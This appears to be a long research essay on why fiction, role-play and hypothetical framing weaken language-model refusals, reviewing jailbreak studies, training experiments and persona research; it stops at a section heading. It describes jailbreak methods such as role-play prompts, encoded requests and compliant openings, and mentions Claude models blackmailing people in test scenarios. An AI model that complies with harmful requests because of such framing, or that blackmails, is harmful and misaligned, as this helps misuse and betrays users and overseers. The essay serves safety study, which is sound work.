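# Do the explanations of why fictional and hypothetical framing weakens language model safeguards compete with one another?

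## What framing does to a safety-trained model, and what has to be explained

Framing vulnerability is the tendency of a language model to comply with a request inside a fiction, role or hypothetical that it refuses when asked plainly. It matters because developers rely on refusal to protect against misuse, and a user can set up a frame in a few ordinary sentences. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some about how developers train models and others about what happens while a model writes its answer. Whether these explanations compete depends on what each of them explains.

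### From predicting text to refusing requests

A large language model is a network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that could come next. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" is close enough here.) In pretraining, developers adjust those numbers until the network predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text, which includes the speech of swindlers as well as bank clerks. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, point out that this already gives a model the ability to play characters, since predicting a line of dialogue means predicting what that speaker would say.

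The next stage is post-training, which Lu and colleagues describe as teaching the model to play one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Its methods include training the model further on selected conversations and rewarding it based on human ratings. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A refusal is any answer that declines the request, with or without a reason or a safer alternative. The same network produces refusals and recipes by the same procedure. Developers often also run separate filtering programs, which can block an answer that the model has already begun to write.

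The model produces an answer one word at a time. The network computes probabilities for the next word from the request, the software picks a word and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the request and the words before it. The network does not have to determine the whole answer before the first word appears. Because each word becomes input for the next, an answer that opens with an apology gives the network a different text to continue than one that opens with a line of story. Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, and they produce it in the same way.

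### The swindler's letter

Suppose a user asks a model for a letter that would persuade a stranger to pay a fee for a prize that does not exist. The model declines, and perhaps offers to explain how people can recognise such letters. The user then asks for a chapter of a novel in which a swindler writes one. The model writes the chapter and includes the complete letter. The harm is mild, but anyone could copy the letter out of the chapter and send it, because the fictional framing changed only the text around it.

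Many chapters about swindlers are harmless, and a model that refused to write any of them would be a poor writing assistant. Evaluators therefore have to count wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), an index of model safety, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. An explanation of framing vulnerability should likewise account for the letter without implying that the model will comply with any request framed as fiction.

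It also helps to count only cases in which the model refuses the harmful request when it stands alone, since otherwise there is no refusal for the frame to overturn. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) apply this rule to role-play prompts in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They also count loss of refusal separately from harmful compliance, because a model may stop refusing and still write nothing useful to a swindler, such as a chapter in which the letter stays vague. An explanation therefore has to account for the difference between how a model responds to a harmful request alone and how the same model responds to that request inside a frame.

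### How far the vulnerability reaches in current models

Anthropic had policy experts read the transcripts of harmful-request tests on its model Claude Opus 5. Across several subject areas, the failures they saw were concentrated in requests presented as mockups, fiction or role-play. In those cases, the model was more willing to produce content that it might have declined if the user's harmful intent had been clearer.

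The problem persisted in Anthropic's next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) reports that reviewers judged the model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the task as an academic or historical exercise. The reviewers added that such patterns "were not pervasive".

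Figures exist for harmful requests as a whole. Anthropic tested single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted the share of answers that did not facilitate the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on its own and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) includes reminders of safety rules. Opus 5 scored 96.34% and 98.54%. By a deliberately conservative standard, Fable 5.1 therefore gave a harmful answer to about one in 19 requests on its own and about one in 200 with the system prompt. Both tests left out the extra safeguards of the finished product, which is appropriate here because the explanations concern the model and not the filters around it.

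The rates do not show how much of that 5% is due to fiction. Most of the gap between the bare Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. This failure differs from the swindler's letter and in one respect reverses it, since the answer opened with a refusal and became harmful afterwards. The child-safety tests are a little more relevant to framing. The bare model behaved appropriately throughout 84% of longer conversations (plus or minus 6 points), against 100% on claude.ai, and reviewers describe conversations in which it accepted an academic or protective framing and gave operational detail. Anthropic considered that detail no real help to an offender, since the protective literature already contains it.

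These findings describe the previous version of the model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on 9 November. For other developers, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to obtain answers that a model would normally refuse. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. But the tracker covers jailbreaks in general, and developers take special care to block help with chemical weapons, so neither figure applies to swindlers' letters.

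*The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed*, a small test by Telos, isolates role-play. In May 2026, Telos ran twelve frontier models ten times each on a role-play in which the user begins to show real distress without leaving the fiction. Only one of the five providers had a flagship range that handled this consistently. Telos is a little-known evaluator and used a single scenario, so the result is weak evidence of how often models fail, but it suggests that the weakness is not limited to one company.

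How much framing weakens current models is known only roughly. Leading models refuse the great majority of harmful requests, and in at least one of them the remaining failures are concentrated in requests that use fiction or similar frames. Neither Anthropic's nor Gray Swan's overall rates come from comparing the same request with and without a frame. Researchers who want that comparison usually make it themselves, on models whose internals they can inspect.

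### Looking inside the network

A network of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word of the text. Activations carry what the network has computed so far. A single number in the list may not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns in the activations that they can measure, add or remove, and that they take to represent a property such as harmfulness.

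Researchers usually find a direction by subtraction. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a benign one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format but no harmful goal. The swindler's letter, for example, might be paired with a letter inviting a stranger to enter a genuine prize draw. They averaged the activations for each set and took the difference between the two averages. This cancels most of what the sets share and leaves the contrast between harmful and harmless.

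They then did the same with every request inside a role-play and asked how much of the contrast survived. If r is the contrast for plain requests and δ the contrast for framed ones, the score is, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the division stable,

(δ · r) / (r · r)

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A score near 1 means that the framed contrast is about as strong along the original direction as the plain one. A score near 0 means that little of it remains there. They took the measurement at two places, over the words of the request and at the markers that come just before the answer. When role-play overturned the refusal, the contrast stayed strong at the request and weakened where the answer begins. If the swindler's letter follows this pattern, the network still registers the difference between a swindle and a real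 prize draw as it reads the request, and much of that difference has faded by the time it starts to write.

A direction in a model's activations can also represent a character. Lu and colleagues had three models answer a set of questions as themselves and then in up to 275 roles. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the default assistant and called the result the Assistant Axis. It roughly measures how far a model has moved from the character it learned in post-training.

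Such a measurement shows only that an activation and a behaviour occur together. To find out whether one produces the other, researchers use an intervention, in which they deliberately change one part of the system and let the rest respond. Chowdhury and colleagues left the role-play prompt as it was, added the missing part of the contrast back into the activations just before the answer, and checked whether refusal returned. They report that undoing selected changes of this kind restores refusal. They also ran the reverse test, removing the direction while the model handled a plain request to see whether refusal fell. Lu and colleagues found that pushing activations away from the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis made models more likely to identify as someone else.

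### Four ways to hear "why did it comply?"

Suppose someone now asks why the model wrote the swindler's letter. The question is less clear than it looks, because people who ask it may have different comparisons in mind. (Philosophers call such questions contrastive.)

A developer may want to know why this model complied when a better-trained one would have refused the same chapter. The two models differ in their training, so the answer must lie in the examples and rewards that one received and the other did not. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 voiced an extremist persona more readily than Mythos 5 raises the same kind of question.

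The comparison may also be between prompts, as when we ask why the model wrote the letter for the novel but refused when the user asked for it outright. Training is the same in both cases, so the answer must identify something about the chapter that made the difference. "The fiction" is probably too coarse an answer. Chowdhury and colleagues split their role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a closing set of instructions, and tested all eight combinations of including or omitting each one. A component that had little effect alone could become influential when combined with the others.

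Someone reading the finished chapter may also wonder why the model kept complying once it had begun. It could have started the story and stopped when it reached the letter, or had the swindler interrupted. This question takes the opening as given and is about the words after it, which depend on the opening because the network's own output becomes part of its input. The drug answers of Fable 5.1 show that an answer can start one way and continue in another.

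An engineer with access to the activations may instead want to know what in the network made the difference. A good answer identifies particular layers, word positions or directions and predicts what will happen when someone changes them.

A full answer to one of these questions can leave another unanswered. Suppose the developer learns that the safety training contained no novels. That might fully explain why a rival model, trained on thousands of them, refuses the chapter. It would not help the engineer work out which activations to look at, or explain why the model carried on when it got to the letter itself.

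### The explanations, and what to ask of them

Four explanations of framing vulnerability are in common use:

- Coverage gap, also called mismatched generalization: safety training did not reach framed requests, although the model's abilities did.
- Competing objectives: training rewarded both helpfulness and safety, and framing tips the balance towards helpfulness.
- Persona attribution: framing changes which character the model takes to be speaking, and so whose values shape the answer.
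- Shallow refusal: safety training mainly changed the first few words of an answer, so an answer that starts otherwise runs on unchecked.

Each explanation sounds plausible for the swindler's letter. There are as many explanations as readings of the why-question, but that doesn't show that they match one to one. An explanation may fit two readings or none.

The first question is whether the explanations compete. Two hypotheses compete when accepting one gives reason to doubt the other, even if both could be true. In this case, the explanations would compete if evidence that the model had taken the swindler to be the one speaking gave us reason to doubt that the safety training lacked fiction.

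The other question is which of the explanations are mechanistic, that is, which identify the system's parts, what those parts do and how their organisation produces the behaviour. The risk is redescription, a supposed explanation that only restates the behaviour in other words. "The story got past the model's safeguards" is plainly a redescription. "The model took on the swindler's persona" might be one too, unless there is a way to tell which persona a model has taken on other than by reading the letter it wrote.

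## Explanations from training: coverage gaps and competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed both the coverage gap and competing objectives, and traced them "to the level of data and training". Other researchers still use the pair as a standard account. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well safeguards hold up when a request changes style, cites them as the two weaknesses that jailbreaks "mechanistically" exploit. Yet both explanations describe how developers trained the model, not anything inside the network. The coverage gap concerns which examples they used, and competing objectives concern what they rewarded.

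### What each explanation claims

A coverage gap is a region of inputs to which pretraining generalizes but safety training does not. An input is in the gap if it differs so much from the safety examples that the refusal learned from them does not carry over. Being absent from those examples is not enough, because no developer can list every harmful request, and models refuse many that they never saw in training.

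The clearest case in *Jailbroken* is a harmful request written in a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 probably learned the encoding in pretraining, but its safety training probably included no requests written that way. The same explanation for the swindler's letter would be that the model learned how novels are written from millions of pages of fiction, but its refusal training used requests that looked nothing like a novel.

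*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) gives one possible reason why refusal carries over to new situations less well than ability does. In its experiments, programs learned to steer a simulated system by imitating a teacher. They copied a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on the tasks they had trained on, but had considerably more trouble extending the safe teacher's behaviour to new tasks. In the mathematical version of the problem, the right action can change more sharply from one task to the next when it also has to be safe. Steering a simulated system is very different from writing fiction, but a small change to a chapter can likewise turn a harmless letter into one that could be used to do harm.

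Competing objectives are easier to see in a formula. In simplified form, training looks for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average over training requests of (H + λS) − β · D(π, π₀)

H is the reward for helpfulness, S is the reward for safety, and λ sets how much safety counts relative to helpfulness. π₀ is the pretrained model. D measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the pretrained ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. (D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the new model's answers.) Developers include this penalty partly because a model trained on reward alone can drift into odd text that scores well. Wei and colleagues point to such a penalty in the objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, which also had a term for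 continuing to predict pretraining text well.

Suppose that only two answers are possible, complying and refusing. The best model under this objective then satisfies

log odds of complying = log odds under π₀ + (ΔH + λΔS) / β

where ΔH and ΔS are the rewards for complying minus the rewards for refusing. Take some invented numbers, with β equal to 1. For the plain request for a swindler's letter, let the pretrained log odds be 1, ΔH be 2 and λΔS be −6. The total is −3, and the model complies about 5% of the time. Now the user asks for the chapter. Stories rarely break off for an apology, so the pretrained log odds rise to 3, and a finished chapter is worth more to a novelist than a refusal, so ΔH rises to 4. The safety term is still −6, but the total is now +1 and the model complies about 73% of the time.

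Pretraining can pull towards compliance too, although people often summarise competing objectives as helpfulness against safety. The formula also shows how a coverage gap could arise, because its average covers only training requests. If these include no harmful requests inside stories, S never scores an answer to one, and the model's response to such a request depends on how it generalises from its training requests.

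### What the 2023 experiments tested

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in the spring of 2023, so their success rates are out of date. They tried 30 ways of presenting a request, including a control that left it unchanged, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. They then tried the three most effective methods on 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing the methods. They labelled the answers by hand as refusals, harmful answers or unclear. On every model, at least one method worked for each of the 32 requests. On the larger set, at least one of the three methods worked for 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3.

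These rates show how weak the safeguards were. To explain why they were weak, the paper relies on ablations, which remove or reverse one ingredient of a method to see whether the effect disappears. When one method called for an agreeable opening to the answer, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the 32 requests, compared with 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. Another method imposed style rules that ruled out the usual language of refusal. It produced harmful answers to 25% of requests, and to none when the researchers inverted the rules. They took this as evidence that the conflict with refusing mattered, not just the extra instructions.

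The numbers behind these percentages are small. On GPT-4, one opening led to harmful answers to seven requests and the other to two. Neither led to any on Claude v1.3, so that ablation provides no evidence about Claude. The evidence for a coverage gap is less clear. GPT-4 answered 34% of requests harmfully when both the request and the answer were encoded, 9% when only the request was, and 6% when only the answer was. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but the difference between 9% and 6% is a single request. Most of the effect came from encoding both, which a gap in the coverage of requests does not explain by itself.

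The explanations are about training, but the experiments changed only prompts. The results show which features of a prompt affected models whose training data and rewards the researchers could not see. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their confirmation as indirect.

### A model that refused the frame

The 30 methods included four role-play prompts popular online at the time. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to between 0% and 75% of requests under these prompts. For Claude v1.3, the paper's text gives a rate of 0% for all four, but its detailed results show 9% (three of 32 requests) for one of them. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play.

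If so, this supports the coverage-gap explanation, because developers can reduce harmful compliance to almost nothing by including role-play in safety training. The comparison would be stronger with a version of Claude v1.3 that lacked the role-play training, but outsiders had no such model to test.

But under two of the four prompts, Claude v1.3 also refused to name a mythical creature when the researchers put that harmless question inside the same kind of role-play. The model has probably learned to refuse the role-play itself, and may not have learned to detect harmful requests within it.

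This makes "covered by safety training" ambiguous. A developer could train the model only on stories it should refuse to write, and the model might then refuse stories in general. Or the developer could include both harmful and harmless stories, so that the model has to learn to tell them apart. Only the mixed training gives much reason to expect a model that writes chapters about swindlers but keeps the swindlers' letters vague. Counting the role-play examples in the training data would not distinguish these cases.

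The finding is limited evidence because it rests on one harmless question. The role-play prompts also told the model to behave immorally, and refusing to play such a part at all is a defensible policy. With one of the other two prompts, Claude v1.3 refused all 32 harmful requests and answered the harmless question correctly, as it would if its training had good coverage.

### Why scale was not supposed to help

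Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not remove either problem. Coverage gaps would persist because scaling also gives models new abilities, which can create new gaps. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests and gave harmful answers to only 3% of them, against 34% for the more capable GPT-4. They therefore call for safety-capability parity, in which safety mechanisms are as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot read a code, for example, cannot block a harmful answer written in it.

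Fiction fits this argument less well than codes do. The same four role-play prompts produced harmful answers for 66% to 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and each worked less often on GPT-4. Even the weaker model could already play a role, so role-play was not a new ability that safety training had yet to cover.

According to the competing-objectives argument, more data cannot remove the conflict because the training objective itself adds up terms that can pull in opposite directions. This is right, but it doesn't determine how often the wrong term outweighs the others. In the invented example, doubling λ reduces compliance with the framed request from 73% to under 1%, but the model will also refuse harmless chapters if the safety reward cannot distinguish them from harmful ones. Better data can improve that distinction and so reduce refusals of harmless chapters. Scale may therefore make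 harmful answers much rarer without removing the conflict, which is consistent with leading models now refusing the great majority of harmful requests.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fully resolving the conflict may require developers to build in human values from pretraining onwards. Attempts at something similar have had mixed results. In early results from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, models trained before post-training on documents about well-behaved AI systems scored much the same on realistic chat and agent tests as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success at Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained a model on documents about its intended values and stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. Both teams started from models that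 were already pretrained, so neither result shows what would happen if developers did this from the beginning.

### One pretext under two headings

Suppose the user says that the swindler's letter is for a class on fraud prevention. If the model writes it, the cause could be a coverage gap, if safety training included direct requests for fraudulent letters but none presented as teaching material. The cause could equally be competing objectives, since training rewarded the model for helping teachers. The prompt alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

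Published papers differ on which explanation covers disguised requests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a harmful request disguised as an educational inquiry as its example of competing objectives, and puts invented scenarios and personas under the same heading. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) treats popular jailbreak prompts and persuasive pretexts as inputs outside the safety training data, which makes them a coverage problem. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) says that disguised requests exploit both competing objectives and coverage gaps. Even *Jailbroken* lists role-play mainly under competing objectives but puts a request for an article in the manner of a particular website under mismatched generalization,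 although both ask the model to write in someone else's voice.

The boundary between these explanations and shallow refusal is no clearer. Wei and colleagues explain the effect of an agreeable opening in two steps. The model produces the opening because training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would then be an unlikely continuation in the text the model learned from, so the model carries on into the harmful answer. Other researchers later measured this tendency to continue an answer once begun and treated it as a separate explanation. In a closely related case, someone writes the compliant opening directly into the model's answer. Peláez-González and colleagues classify this case under mismatched generalization, so the same tendency appears under that heading as well as competing objectives.

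### Changing the training

A more direct test is to change the training. If a coverage gap is the cause, broadening the safety data should strengthen the safeguards even when the rewards stay the same. If the cause is competing objectives, increasing the reward for helpfulness or task success should weaken them even with the same safety data.

Wang, Qin and colleagues started with pretrained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on plain harmful requests paired with short refusals, and another on the same requests with written reasoning about safety guidelines before each refusal. Training for both versions also included ordinary helpful instructions, but not the disguised requests used in the tests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

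| Test requests | 8B, refusals only | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Coded text | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Historical framing | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasive framing | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |

The columns for refusals alone show a clear coverage gap, since the models refused nearly all plain requests but often failed on everything else. Adding more plain examples did not reliably help. With a large training set instead of a small one, harmful answers to the online jailbreaks rose from 31.5% to 45.5% in the smaller model and from 55% to 70% in the larger. However, the large set had about six times as many harmful requests and twelve times as many helpful ones, so the change may also have shifted the balance towards helpfulness.

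The researchers argue that the models already had the knowledge they needed. When they counted only the best of the smaller model's 64 answers to each request, its failure rate on online jailbreaks fell from 45.5% to 5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused at random 7% of the time would refuse at least once in 64 attempts on 99% of requests.

In a test that bears more directly on fiction, the researchers used an automated attack that rewrites a request until it works. Most of its successes relied on an invented role or scenario. The 70-billion-parameter model trained to reason still gave harmful answers to 58% of these requests. Adding a guideline about roles at the time of answering cut this to 4%. For the model trained only on refusals, the same guideline lowered the rate only from 94% to 84%. A written rule apparently helps a model that has learned to apply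 rules, at least when its writers have already seen the failures. The study measured helpfulness through coding, mathematics and tool use, so it doesn't show whether the improved models would still write a harmless story.

In a smaller version of the experiment, step-by-step reasoning alone nearly eliminated failures on coded text, but the failure rate on online jailbreaks was still 30%, about the same as with refusals alone. That rate fell to 4.5% only when the model also had to rate the safety of its reasoning and base its final answer on the rating. One model that was not required to base its answer on the rating gave its draft a safety score of zero and still produced the harmful answer.

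Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, found something similar by a more unusual method. They trained three small reasoning models on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether staying up late makes your life longer. Fewer than 1% of these were classed as safety-related. They then gave the models ordinary safety training that contained no jailbreaks. On a set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen3-8B, one of the three, gave unsafe or controversial answers 77% of the time before this training, 65% after safety training alone, and 41% after trick questions followed by safety training. Across all models and tests, adding the trick questions lowered the rate by an average of 12 percentage points compared with safety training alone. Wrongful refusals rose by up to two points. The researchers ran each training setup only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

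They also offer a mathematical account of when such training should transfer. In simplified form, the distance by which a disguise moves the model's internal representation of a request is at most

ρ (A cos α + L sin α)

Here ρ is the size of the change in surface features such as wording and framing. The angle α measures how far that change points away from the kinds of surface variation present in training. A becomes smaller as the model gets better at ignoring the variation it trained on, and L is its sensitivity to variation absent from training. Training controls the whole effect when α is zero and provides no guarantee when α is 90 degrees. "Coverage" is therefore more usefully understood as whether training varied the surface of requests in the relevant ways, even if the topics were different. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not measure these quantities in their models, so the bound is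 a way of thinking about the results and not yet a test of them.

The analysis of the models' written reasoning is harder to explain by a simple coverage gap. After safety training, models that had seen the trick questions and models that had not were about equally good at working out what a disguised request was really asking for. But the models that had seen them were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to settle the matter with a safety rule before any harmful planning began. This suggests that many failures happened after the model had worked out the real request.

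Kutasov and colleagues directly compared a coverage gap and bad incentives as explanations, though for the behaviour of AI agents rather than for responses to framed requests. They asked why Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people in fictional test scenarios, and concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible, because almost all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat without tools. Yet filling the gap with about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios very like the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in such examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

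The same team tried adding frames to existing safety training. They left the harmful user requests unchanged, but gave the model tools it didn't need and more elaborate background instructions, some of which described a situation where helping would supposedly be acceptable. Behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster than with the original requests alone, by a small but significant margin. This comes close to testing the coverage gap explanation, but the experiment measured transfer to agent scenarios, not to new stories or roles.

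Other methods also work on unfamiliar requests without large collections of framed requests. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), training on 5,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies raised the share of safe answers on unfamiliar kinds of request from 31% to 86%. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained models mainly on how a principled character would answer personality and values questionnaires, with only a few jailbreaks, and reports better transfer to unseen types of jailbreak than standard refusal training. But training on written rules does not always transfer. *UniGuard* (2026) added safety policies to the training of a separate filtering model, whose score rose from 65 to 70 on a test in the matching format but barely changed on tests in other formats.

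Fewer experiments change the rewards or other parts of training, but those that do give some support to the competing objectives explanation. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training models on harmless reasoning problems made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, even without a jailbreak, and that adding a small amount of safety reasoning data largely reversed this effect. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that training agents to succeed at tasks improved their permitted work but also increased profitable rule violations. Safety training reduced the violations, including in a new setting with different documents and tools. The agent result fits competing objectives more closely, because the same training had both effects. The reasoning result is harder to interpret, because the extra training may simply have weakened what the models had learned about refusing.

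## Explanations from the model at work: persona attribution and shallow refusal

Even if different training would have made the model refuse the swindler's chapter, that doesn't explain how the model got from the request to the finished letter. Persona attribution and shallow refusal are two proposed explanations. Persona attribution concerns whose words the model is producing, and shallow refusal concerns how far into an answer safety training still has an effect.

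### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest account of persona attribution, though it does not claim to have originated the idea. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) had already compared a chatbot to an improvising actor who keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the dialogue goes on.

In the persona selection model, a network learns a probability distribution over characters, or personas, during pretraining. Each post-training example is then evidence about what one persona, the Assistant, is like. If the Assistant refuses in an example, hypotheses about its character that predicted a refusal become more probable and the others less so. Some uncertainty about the Assistant remains after training, and each conversation narrows it further.

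Some of the evidence comes from training that had unexpectedly wide effects. Models that learned to slip security flaws into code, for example, also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by the sort of character who would write such code. Someone who sabotages a user's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. The wider effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, because doing what a user asked is only weak evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns acting rather than bullying from playing a bully in a school play.

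### The same idea as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Let c be a character and x the conversation so far. Then

P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / Σ P(x | c′) P(c′)

P(c) is the probability of the character after training, and P(x | c) is how likely this conversation would be if c were the next to speak. The sum runs over all characters c′ and makes the probabilities add up to one. The chance of compliance is then an average over characters:

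P(comply | x) = Σ P(c | x) P(comply | x, c)

*R²A* (2026), which proposes a way of matching personas to tasks, splits a model's behaviour into the same two factors and calls them persona selection and persona realization. It describes the split as functional, meaning the network need not contain a separate part for each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two characters are possible, a careful Assistant who would write the swindler's letter 2% of the time and a swindler who would write it 95% of the time. Pretraining makes the careful character 2.5 times as likely as the swindler. Safety training then adds one example of a refusal. The careful character refuses 98% of the time and the swindler 5%, so this example multiplies the odds in favor of the careful character by 19.6, to 49 to 1. (Real training uses many examples, each of which changes the model only slightly.) If the plain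 request is equally likely to precede either character's words, the odds stay at 49 to 1 and the model complies about 4% of the time.

Suppose the user then asks for the chapter, and this request is 50 times as likely to come before a swindler's words as before the Assistant's. The odds drop to roughly even, and the model complies about 49% of the time. The effect of training is as strong as before in this example, but the frame supplies enough evidence to offset it.

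In a real model, the starting odds probably favour the Assistant heavily. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that post-training leaves the distribution over characters far from even, and that the Assistant is distinct in both the network's activations and its behaviour.

### Does the Assistant leave, or does it write the letter?

The invented model would also comply about 49% of the time if the odds stayed at 49 to 1 in favour of the Assistant, but the Assistant's own chance of writing the letter rose from 2% to 48% because the letter is for a novel. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by counting letters.

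"Framing changes who is speaking" can therefore mean two things. The swindler may replace the Assistant, so that the swindler's values shape the answer. A developer would then need training that keeps the Assistant in place. Or the Assistant may remain and write the swindler's lines, as a novelist would. The fault then lies in the Assistant's standards for fiction, and the developer would need to teach it what to leave out of a story.

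Training a model to refuse plain requests cannot teach it where the Assistant should stop when writing a novel. An Assistant that would keep the letter vague and one that would write it in full would both refuse the plain request, so the training example does not change the relative odds of the two. This is the same coverage gap, described in terms of characters.

The comparison with the school play supports the authorship explanation. If writing insecure code on request is weak evidence of malice, writing a villain's lines on request should be weak evidence that the villain has taken over. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests another reason to be cautious about the replacement explanation. It defines a persona as a stable, recognisable profile of beliefs, values and traits, and notes that many characters a model plays may not have one. A swindler who appears in a single chapter may be too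 thinly drawn to have values that could govern the model's answer.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the Assistant inside the network. These are additional networks that break an activation down into a small number of features, each with its own direction and often a recognisable meaning. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, they compared ordinary answers, answers in one of four assigned roles, and stories. They then strengthened or suppressed individual features to see how each one changed the text.

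The model kept much of the Assistant persona when it was assigned a role. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role, including a factory robot and a dog. In stories, the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples, with one exception early in the network. Other features were active in both roles and stories but rarely in ordinary answers. When the researchers suppressed two of these, the text stopped reading as if the character were speaking and instead read like an Assistant trying to write a story or portray a character.

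So the answer may depend on the frame. An assigned role looks more like authorship, or at least a mixture, while a story looks more like replacement. But the evidence for stories is ambiguous. The Assistant has no lines in a story, so its habits of reassuring people and offering help could be absent even if it were the author. The study also used emotional conversations and harmless characters. It checked its main findings on a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but did not test whether the features that disappear in stories are related to refusal.

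Behaviour in longer role-play suggests that the Assistant acts as the persona's author. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models act as characters from books and scripts, and compared each decision with the one the model made without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. Where they differed, the model cautiously held back when the character would have pressed on. Lu and colleagues likewise found that one of their models, Qwen 3 32B, usually still identified itself as an AI when playing a human role. The model's caution in character is hard to reconcile with the persona completely replacing the Assistant. It also makes the vulnerability to framing harder to explain, since the Assistant's caution apparently survives many frames but fails in some.

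### How much do characters explain?

Marks and colleagues do not claim that characters explain everything an AI assistant does. They describe a spectrum of views, which differ mainly in whether the network has goals of its own:

- On the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. It could serve a goal that none of them has, for instance by switching character whenever the user seems bored.
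- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

They also consider intermediate possibilities, in which a second human-like character might be playing the Assistant, or the story as a whole might determine what happens. The second matters most for fiction. A novel about a swindler may call for a complete letter because the plot depends on it, whatever the values of the swindler or the Assistant. If so, someone who knew everything about both characters could still fail to predict whether the letter would be vague or usable.

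One of their experiments counts against the simplest version of the operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had it continue the message. In the example they report, the model gave the outcome leading to the preferred task a probability of 88%, and the other outcome 1%. Across many variants, the pretrained version typically gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. If this happens in fiction too, some of the Assistant's caution could carry over into a swindler's lines even under replacement.

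Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the matter, and they attribute some apparent counterexamples to the network simulating the Assistant badly. Anthropic says in a shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, that it is confident the model captures an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure how complete the account is, or whether it will hold as post-training grows.

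### A refusal a few words deep

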